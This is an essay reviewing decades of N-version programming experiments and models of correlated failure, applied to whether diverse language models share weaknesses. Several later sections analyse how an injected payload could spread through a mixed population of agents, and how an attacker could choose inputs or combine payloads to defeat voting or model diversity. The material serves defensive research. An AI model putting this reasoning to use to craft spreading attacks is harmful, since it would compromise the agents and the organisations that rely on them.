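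There was also a dispute about scale. The missile specification was six pages long, while a later UCLA flight-control study had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both were small, since a medium-sized program in industry has 50,000 lines or more. They also said the UCLA document was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. This point seems fair, and it applies to any attempt at diversity where the versions must work together closely.

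The critics also cited their own flight-control study, in which only one pair of faults among the 82 removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a voting system compares outputs and different faults can cause coincident failures. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence.

Joseph also questioned what counts as failure. If two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the vote has no majority and the system does not output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. That is clearly right for an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's distinction matters more for a railway that can safely turn its signals red.

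The use of students is the hardest criticism to dismiss, although the UCLA experiments had used them as well. Knight and Leveson offered some evidence that experience does not prevent correlated failures. One California participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had no professional experience. But this is only one programmer, so the experiment cannot show how programs from 27 professional teams would have performed.

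Much of the anger was about a conclusion Knight and Leveson had not drawn, that N-version programming was useless. They claimed only that independence failed for this particular problem, and said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. A system might still reach the required reliability with more versions, provided its designers accounted for coincident failures when calculating reliability. Until there was more evidence, they advised against relying on the method in crucial systems whose reliability analysis assumed independence.

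### Later experiments with human programmers

The next large test, a study NASA sponsored in 1985, had more resources. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program, as Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The program served a navigation instrument with eight motion sensors on four faces of a pyramid-like block. It had to detect failed sensors and estimate the vehicle's acceleration from the working ones. The study followed a development method close to the one UCLA recommended, and Kelly was a co-author. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

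*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) examines the mistakes. To find a bad sensor, the program compares the four faces in pairs, making six comparisons. Five of the twenty versions, from three of the universities, mishandled the case where exactly four comparisons are out of tolerance. Their programmers had generally assumed that this would never happen. The same oversight led to different errors in the code. One version declared that the whole system had failed, another made no attempt to find the bad sensor, and a third gave the wrong answer in only three of the 15 possible combinations.

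Error masking can't explain much of this, because the navigation problem gives it little scope, as Bishop notes. He estimates that a vote among three of the NASA versions failed, on average, only a quarter as often as a single version. But depending on the instrument's operating mode, 60% to 80% of the possible trios outvoted every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

Seventeen years after the NASA project, 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for the same instrument from a corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) tested the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, each involving two programs.

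That is close to the 63 or so that chance would produce given the four failure rates, but partly because opposite deviations cancelled out. One pair failed together on 25 inputs, when independence predicts about eight. Another pair should have overlapped on about 17 inputs and never did. A third overlapped on 32, close to the expected 37. Both pairs that overlapped included the same badly written program, and without it there would have been no coincident failures. Its programmers had typed in answers to particular test cases instead of calculating them.

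This is the best recorded result for N-version programming, though it rests on only four faulty programs. The gain is also smaller than Cai and colleagues report. They calculate that a vote among three programs is about 15,000 times as reliable as one program, but they count each coincident failure as affecting only one trio. Two failing programs would outvote any of the other 32, so each coincident failure affects 32 trios. Correcting this reduces the gain to about 450-fold, which is still very large.

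Specifications were a major source of shared faults in the other experiments that Bishop reviews. In one project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Every fault the researchers found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults affected one program each, and two affected a pair.

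In a German reactor study, only 12 of 104 faults initially came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, ten of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those that came from the shared specification. If safety testing has a similar effect on language models, the attacks that survive it could be more likely than the average attack to work on several models. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to judge diversity by how models respond to old attacks that their developers have already dealt with.

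Better development did help, as Avizienis and his colleagues had argued. In a 1993 flight-control study, Lyu and He made sure that every team received and acted on every correction to the specification. Their acceptance tests were also far more extensive. Of 12 versions, seven had no known faults after the first acceptance test and 11 had none after the second. Bishop puts the remaining faults at about 0.05 per thousand lines of code, compared with around three in the Knight–Leveson programs. After the first test, when five versions were still faulty, a vote among three versions failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single version.

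Both sides were partly right. A careful process greatly reduces the number of faults, and if at most one version in a trio is faulty, the vote will always be right. But where several versions remain faulty, they can still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Shape of Code describes a 2026 repetition of the missile experiment in which programs written by AI coding agents also failed together much more often than expected by chance.

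### What voting still gains

The Knight–Leveson data show that diversity helped, although people often cite the result as a reason to reject it altogether. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated the average failure rate of every possible trio of the 27 programs. A single program failed on 698 inputs in a million on average, and a two-out-of-three vote failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold.

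| Experiment | Versions | Average improvement from a vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 19-fold |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 4-fold |
| Lyu and He, after the first acceptance test | 12 | 13-fold |
| Cai and colleagues, corrected | 34 | about 450-fold |

These figures are averages, but an organisation gets only one system. The same three researchers note in a survey, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), that some trios of Knight–Leveson programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so an organisation that happened to pick one of those would have gained nothing from voting.

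Students wrote nearly all these programs, but the survey also describes a 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which professional programmers built a system to commercial standards. The system ran one version and switched to a second when a check rejected the first version's output. This prevented about 70% of the failures that the first version would have caused alone, which is useful but far less than the thousandfold improvements expected if versions failed independently.

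Whether such gains justify the cost depends on what else the money could buy. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, compared several ordinary programs running in parallel with a single program built to the highest available standard. Hatton concluded that the parallel programs were significantly better and were cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton accepted that the programs fail together more often than chance predicts, but the conclusion holds as long as voting brings a larger improvement than spending the same effort on one program.

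Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to use diverse software. Airbus used separately written software for the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing valued as a defence against mistakes in the requirements. Operating records haven't resolved the disagreement. When Littlewood and colleagues wrote their survey, no one had reported a catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse software, but they considered this only weak evidence that the diversity had helped.

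Hatton also expected the advantage of diversity to grow as reliability targets rose. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst Knight–Leveson programs one at a time to simulate a better development process. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after 15 programs had been removed, which broadly supports Hatton. The NASA data show the opposite trend. Voting reduced failures 12-fold and 64-fold in the two sensor conditions where single programs failed most often, but only two- to five-fold in the four conditions where they were more reliable.

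Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and removing programs after the fact only roughly approximates the effect of better engineering. Littlewood and colleagues' preliminary modelling allowed both trends, and they thought it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict which one a particular project would follow. The same question applies to language models. As developers make them harder to attack, the few payloads that still work might carry over to other models more or less often than earlier ones did.

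## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why separately written programs fail together, a year before Knight and Leveson published their results. Some inputs are harder than others for nearly every programmer, and this alone makes failures overlap.

### Some inputs are harder for everyone

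Many different programmers could write a program for a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on x. Commissioning a program amounts to picking one of these programmers at random, so θ(x) is also the probability that the resulting program fails on x.

Eckhardt and Lee give independent development a precise meaning: the choice of the first programmer has no influence on the choice of the second. For any particular input, the chance that both versions fail is then θ(x) × θ(x). But nobody knows which input will come next, so one has to average over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. If E stands for this average,

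P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of the variance, Var(θ), which measures how much θ differs between inputs. Independent failures would give only the term (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Independent development therefore leads to independent failures only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

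Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.1, and no version fails on the rest. A version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on only one in a million.

The gap arises because the first version fails only on hard inputs, so once it has failed, the second version's chance of failing on the same input rises from 0.1% to 10%. In general, this chance is E[θ²] / E[θ]. It corresponds to the transfer ratio t for an attacker who picks a random input that breaks one version and tries it on another.

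Making programs more reliable may or may not reduce the chance that an input that breaks one version also breaks another. Suppose developers reduce the failure rate in the example tenfold, to one input in 10,000. If they do this by making nine-tenths of the hard inputs easy for every version, an input that still breaks one version still has a 10% chance of breaking another. If instead all the hard inputs remain but each now defeats only 1% of versions, that chance falls to 1%. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a report that a language model resists ten times as many attacks as its predecessor does not show whether the remaining attacks transfer to other models.

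Eckhardt and Lee had hardly any data on θ, so they worked with invented distributions. In one of them, 98.98% of inputs cause no failures, 10% of versions fail on the hardest inputs, and an average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would then need 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

Estimating θ from real programs requires many versions. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, a doctoral thesis by van der Meulen (2008), drew them from a programming-contest website with more than 2.5 million submissions to over 1,500 problems. It used each participant's first attempt that was not completely wrong and, for most problems, ran the programs on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Two reliable programs failed together about a hundredth as often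 as a single one failed, a large gain but less than independence would give. The pattern of difficulty also changed greatly as participants corrected their programs, so θ depends on debugging as well as on the problem. The programs were only tens to hundreds of lines long.

Since θ describes an average over everyone who might have written the program, a particular pair of programs can do much better or worse. In the Hong Kong experiment, one pair was expected to fail together on about 17 inputs but never did. Eckhardt and Lee say that such a case doesn't refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove a coin biased.

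### Developing the versions differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁(x) for the first and θ₂(x) for the second. The chance that a version from each method fails on the next input is

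P(both versions fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, Cov(θ₁, θ₂), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which both methods have the same θ, so the covariance is the variance of θ.

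Two methods must differ greatly in which inputs their versions fail on before pairing them does better than independence. In the earlier example, divide the hard 1% of inputs into two equal halves. On the first half, 19% of versions written with method 1 fail, but only 1% of those written with method 2. On the second half, the rates are reversed. An average version still fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions, one from each method, both fail on 0.01 × 0.19 × 0.01 of inputs, or 19 in a million. That is well below the 100 in a million for a single method, but 19 times the rate under independence. For the covariance to be negative at the same average failure rate, fewer than about one in 2,000 of each method's versions could fail on the half where that method does better.

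Both methods find 99% of inputs easy. Each method handles one half of the remaining 1% better than the other half, but even that better half is harder for it than the 99%. Across all inputs, difficulty for one method is therefore still positively correlated with difficulty for the other.

Researchers have seldom found negative correlation. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for the Knight–Leveson programs and a negative one for an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. In their 2001 survey, they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

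Bishop describes a follow-up to the reactor project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, in which researchers modified early versions of the programs so they could switch on each fault separately. Some pairs of faults caused simultaneous failures far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In the pairs that coincided least, both faults affected a yes-or-no output, but one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so whenever one program was wrong, the other was right. Similarly, a language model that errs only by refusing legitimate requests would never fail together with one that errs only by obeying injected instructions. But only the second would spread payloads, so mixing them would be less secure than using the first alone.

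An engineer who knows each component's weaknesses can choose components that compensate for one another. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call this tailored diversity and give the example of hardware units that are most reliable at different temperatures. Software developers rarely attempt it, partly because they seldom know each method's strengths and weaknesses.

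Requiring teams to work differently has had mixed results. In van der Meulen's data, pairing programs in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) brought only a modest extra gain. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012) tested several such requirements, alone and together, on a large population of programs. Some combinations did much better than leaving the differences to chance, but the gains varied greatly between problems, and they rejected the rule that more diversity is always better. Littlewood and Miller's theorems support making design decisions as different as possible, but Feldt (1998) notes in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* that Littlewood and Miller warned their assumptions might not hold in practice.

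Whatever the two methods are, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the two unmixed pairs. This is because the average of (θ₁ − θ₂)² can't be negative, so E[θ₁θ₂] is at most the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. A mixed pair can still do worse than two versions from the better method if the other method is much less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two inferior but very different methods can also beat any pair that includes the best one.

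Language models from different companies are products of different methods in this sense. But no company trains its model to be strong where a rival's is weak, so there is no particular reason to expect a negative covariance between them.

### When an attacker chooses the input

These averages weight each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can send the same rare input every time. Littlewood and Strigini apply the covariance model to security by letting x be an attack and θ(x) the chance that a defence fails to detect it. They note that attackers control the mix of attacks and that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it.

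The highest value of θ therefore matters more to an attacker than the average does. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, a random input makes 0.1% of versions fail on average and a hard one makes 10% fail, so an attacker who can pick a hard input makes 100 times as many versions fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's invented distribution, the factor is about 500.

Tests on random inputs can hide this advantage. Suppose three versions, A, B and C, fail on only three inputs:

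| Input | Occurrences per million | A | B | C | Share of versions that fail | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 | fails | correct | correct | one-third | correct |
| 2 | 495 | correct | correct | fails | one-third | correct |
| 3 | 10 | fails | fails | correct | two-thirds | wrong |

In ordinary use, the versions rarely fail on the same input. Of the 1,000 inputs in a million that cause any failure, 990 break only one version. A majority vote is therefore wrong ten times in a million, while a single version is wrong 337 times on average. But an attacker who finds input 3 can make the vote wrong every time by submitting it.

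Suppose a population of agents is split equally among the three versions, and a payload that worked on all of them would have an R of 2.4. A payload that behaves like input 1 or 2 has an R of 0.8 and dies out, but one that behaves like input 3 has an R of 1.6 and spreads. The average R over the 1,000 failure-causing inputs is 0.81, so someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the population is safe.

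Input 3 is rare, which offers some protection, because someone trying inputs at random would need about 100,000 attempts on average to find it. But an attacker doesn't have to search at random. Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers to show how much the effort of an attack can vary. Breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of breaking into one if each has its own well-chosen password, but almost no extra effort if a single defect opens a back door in every server.

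With text, an attacker can also put several payloads in one message. If inputs 1 and 2 both still worked when combined, the message would compromise A and C, or two-thirds of the population, even though those versions share no weakness.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack, because an average over many types is a poor guide to how well they will work when the mix of attacks changes. For a population of language models, the most informative result would be which type of attack most of them handle badly.

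### A vote and a population

An input can defeat a vote but not a mixed population, or a mixed population but not a vote. In a vote among three randomly chosen versions, the attacker's chance of defeating a majority is 3θ² − 2θ³. In a mixed population, θ is the average success probability in the formula for R, so R = c × θ, where c is the number of agents that each compromised agent exposes.

| θ for the chosen input | Attacker defeats a vote of 3 | Attacker defeats a vote of 21 | R in a population with c = 4 |
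|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | about 0.0001% | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 2.6% | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 83% | 2.4 |

Adding voters helps on inputs where θ, the probability that a version fails, is below one half, and hurts where it is above. In one distribution Eckhardt and Lee invented, seven versions are best and adding more makes the system less reliable. In another, 60% of programmers fail on the only hard inputs, and adding versions always reduces reliability. They thought such a case highly unlikely in ordinary use, but an attacker would look for inputs of this kind.

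The critical value of θ is one half in a vote but 1/c in a population, where c is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent exposes. If c is 4, the critical value is 0.25, so a payload with θ = 0.3 could cause an outbreak even though it would usually lose a vote. If c is 1.5, a payload with θ = 0.6 would die out in the population, with an R of 0.9, even though it would usually win a three-way vote.

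Littlewood and Strigini note that voting is comparatively rare in security. For agents, it would mean having several models read every message and carrying out an action only if most of them proposed it. One advantage of voting is that programs that fail by accident may give different wrong answers, so no wrong answer gets a majority. Kim, Vouk and McAllister point out in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* that wrong answers always agree when only two outputs are possible. A payload can make them agree however many outputs are possible, because it gives every model the same instruction.

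Variety can make a two-out-of-three vote worse. Suppose each of three inputs causes a different pair of versions to fail. Each version is right on one input, but the vote is wrong on all three. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in such a vote.

Mixing versions across a population of agents does not reduce the average number that a given input compromises directly. If an organisation picked one version at random for all its agents, an input with θ = 0.3 would have a 30% chance of compromising every agent that read it and a 70% chance of compromising none. In a fully mixed population, the same input would almost certainly compromise some of the agents that read it, but only about 30% of them.

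Mixing versions is worthwhile if the main danger is further spread or the loss of every agent at once, but not if a single compromised agent can do most of the damage, for example because all the agents can open the same confidential files. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with servers. If an intruder can subvert the whole group through any one server, each additional server is another way in. In the example with three versions, any of the three inputs would compromise someone in the mixed population, whereas only input 3 would work against an organisation that ran only version B.

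## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, both when writing programs and when answering questions. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models' common origins and how much comes from tasks that are hard for any model.

### Coding agents repeat the missile experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the anti-missile specification that students had worked from in the Knight–Leveson experiment. A coding agent is a language model with a tool that lets it write, run and correct program files. The researchers used five tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and ran each with several models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gave 23 agents, each pairing a tool with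 a model. Every agent wrote the program once in each of three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), for a total of 69 combinations.

As in 1986, a program had to get 200 random cases right to enter the experiment, and 48 of the 69 attempts succeeded. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no program, five produced programs that crashed at once, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code notes that the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program.

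The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, under Knight and Leveson's strict definition of failure. Twenty-seven never failed, including all 11 from Codex. One failed on 10,469 inputs, and the other 20 failed on fewer than 1,000 each. Of the 27 student programs, 21 had failed at least once (Ron and colleagues report 24, but Knight and Leveson list six that never failed).

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 115. The excess was much larger within each language:

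| Programs | Number | Expected coincident failures | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 3.7 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 17 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 85 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 155 |

The way of counting explains most of the lower overall ratio, which Ron and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the whole group. An input counts once, however many programs fail on it. Each language had several programs that failed on the same 419 inputs, so combining the languages added only ten coincident failures. The expected number, however, grows with the number of pairs of programs, which rises from 78 for Pascal to 1,128 for all 48 programs. About three-quarters of the 115 expected coincidences involve the one program that failed 10,469 times. The high ratios are therefore not evidence that programs in the same language are more alike.

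Changing the language or the tool made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with about 63% of those in the same language. The figures were 55% for different tools and 65% for the same tool.

The 419 shared failures come from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2, although they do. The Rust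 programs failed only on these two conditions, which links all 419 inputs to this mistake.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity caused some failures in two conditions about angles, where two formulas equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different results under the experiment's rule for comparing rounded numbers. But the circle mistake is an ordinary error on a hard part of the problem, like the students' mistake about points on a straight line.

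The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the 419 inputs: eight in Rust, five in Python and five in Pascal. On average, an input that broke one program had about a 15% chance of breaking each of the others, compared with 1.8% in 1986. If a payload with an R of 2.4 carried over between models at the 15% rate, stopping it would take four equally common models instead of three.

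The worst inputs were also far easier to find. In 1986, two inputs in a million broke eight of the 27 programs, or 30%. In the new experiment, 419 in a million broke 37.5% of the programs, so someone trying random inputs would find one after about 2,400 attempts. If a population were split equally among the 48 programs and each compromised member contacted four others, such an input would have an R of 1.5.

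### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. On average, a single program failed on 387.44 inputs and a trio on 130.99, about a third as many. About 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting did reduce failures, but by much less than the 19-fold improvement it brought to the student programs, and more than half of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures per program.

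Voting did little to reduce failures from the circle mistake. A single program had a 37.5% chance of containing it, and 5,406 trios, or 31%, fail because at least two of their three programs contain it. Another 46 trios fail because they include both of the programs that shared the remaining ten coincident failures. That leaves 11,844 trios that never fail, exactly the number Ron and colleagues report.

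Using only programs from Codex would have avoided every failure, but the acceptance test could not have shown this because all 48 programs passed it. The researchers also used only one specification and ran each combination once, so another run might produce a different set of faulty programs.

### Wrong answers in common

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons between many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards. One, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models' answers to 14,042. The researchers also asked 20 models to rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

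When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that recorded it. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the increase was about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM.

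Part of this accuracy effect may come from mistakes in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question from a hard science test that all four models answered with D, while the answer key had B, and it lists flawed questions among the possible reasons for shared errors. As models improve, a growing share of the answers marked wrong come from flawed questions, so accurate models may appear to share more errors than they do.

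Models from different companies can also be very similar. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't measure how often such cases occur. That frequency matters more for a mixed population, because models that obey the same payload will act alike anyway.

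Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market comes closer to a mixed population. Each of 20 firms uses a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviews the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Good rankings should agree about who is unsuitable, so not all of these rejections are mistakes, but applying to many firms helped much less than the number of firms would suggest.

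### The dispute over the baseline

Any claim that models agree too often requires a baseline, an estimate of how often they would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can largely determine the result. Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors*, and Raghavan on the 2021 paper about algorithmic monoculture.

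A simple baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. The formula predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions, including 4% where both are wrong. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has a 60% chance of getting any hard question right, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on 16% of the hard questions, or 8% of all questions, which is twice the prediction. The correlation between their errors is 0.25. A baseline that accounts for difficulty predicts exactly 8%, so the excess correlation is zero.

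Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for human programmers. To measure it in language models, Jo and colleagues borrowed a formula from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. After fitting the formula to the answers, they measured how strongly the models' remaining errors were correlated.

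Jo and colleagues used almost the same leaderboard data as Kim and colleagues. When they treated every question as equally easy, the models' errors were strongly correlated, slightly more so than under the baselines of two earlier studies. The correlations shrank substantially when they let difficulty vary, and some became slightly negative.

However, this doesn't prove that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues show mathematically that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. The result also depends on which models are in the data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlation almost vanished, and it grew as they added models from other companies. If every model in a dataset makes the same mistakes, the formula can't distinguish a shared weakness from a hard question, so it classes those questions as hard.

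Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real monoculture among the models in the Hugging Face data, which include many openly available models from different contributors. When they allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These tended to follow the models' contributors and families rather than strengths in particular subjects. The HELM results were less clear, because the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or just too similar for the method to detect dependence.

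The choice of baseline matters more for explaining the overlap than for protecting against an exploit. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 8% of questions under either baseline. A payload that is hard for every model to resist would spread through a mixed population even if the models had nothing else in common. Buying unrelated models should help if models fail together because of shared origins, but switching suppliers will change little if the inputs are simply hard.

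### Shared data, base models and training

Overlapping training data is an obvious source of shared mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training collections often contain factual errors, which models may reproduce. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found signs of the same process in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, estimated probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters on the site tended to err on the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models picked up existing human biases from their training text. But the comparison with humans covers only five topics, and the result falls just short of statistical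 significance.

The models may also be less alike than the correlation of 0.77 suggests. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so an unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

Developers also make many models by further training the same base model. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) compares the mistakes models make when they count the items in a list. Llama and OLMo models usually counted too few, while one Qwen model's errors depended on whether the list's length was odd or even. A model's family often predicted the type of mistake better than its size did.

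The same experiment included Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning they were trained on R1's outputs. They still made Qwen's characteristic mistakes. A buyer who paired one with an ordinary Qwen model would therefore get less variety than the different names imply.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also found that closely related models account for some of the overlap. Across 24 models, the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. After Ali corrected for guessing, only a marginal excess remained, linked to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

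But similarity doesn't always come from shared ancestry. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a test of whether distillation explains similarities in how small models represent truth internally. Two models trained from scratch without a teacher model fitted the common pattern better than both Llama models in the study, which Meta had made by distillation. This result concerns internal workings rather than mistakes, but it is a reason not to assume that models without a common ancestor will differ.

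Training on human preferences may add to the overlap. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared the openly available model Tulu 3 before and after this training. The error correlation between copies of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. This shows that the training makes copies of one model behave more alike, but not that it does the same for models from different companies.

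### Ways to reduce shared errors

Begin and colleagues also tested several ways of making a group of forecasting agents more varied. The agents had to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families. With N agents and an error correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

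N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 forecasters and ten agents on different models about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.5 for the copies and 2.5 for the mix.

Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, worked almost as well as mixing models, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Varying how random each agent's answers were lowered it to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. These results come from small models and sets of 50 questions. They also show how roles affect errors made without an attacker, and a role that makes a model more sceptical about trivia may not make it more sceptical about an instruction in an email.

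Buyers could also check whether models with different names actually differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 more recent models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones. The researchers removed the part of this effect due to how often each character occurs, leaving a measure of similarity in how the text is put together.

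They then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167, and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference: the most and least similar pairs scored 0.141 and 0.139.

Tieman and Markou calculated chance agreement separately for each pair of models, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. But they used overall error rates to estimate how often both models would be wrong, so questions that are hard for every model still count towards the excess over chance. They haven't tested whether choosing models with this measure makes a group more reliable.

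A developer could also try to train several different models from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that this can work when a model gets a case wrong because of a random choice during training, since another model trained with new random choices may get it right. But if the data contains too little information about the case, every model trained on it is likely to fail.

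Separate datasets solve this second problem. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a case wrong, three models trained on separate samples will all get it wrong only one time in a thousand. This approach requires more data. If a type of case makes up one example in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Similarly, if several companies trained their models to resist the same collection of known attacks, a kind of attack missing from that collection might work on all their models.

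### Honest mistakes and attacks

No one tried to make the models fail in any of these experiments, so their shared mistakes do not prove that the same attacks would work on different models.
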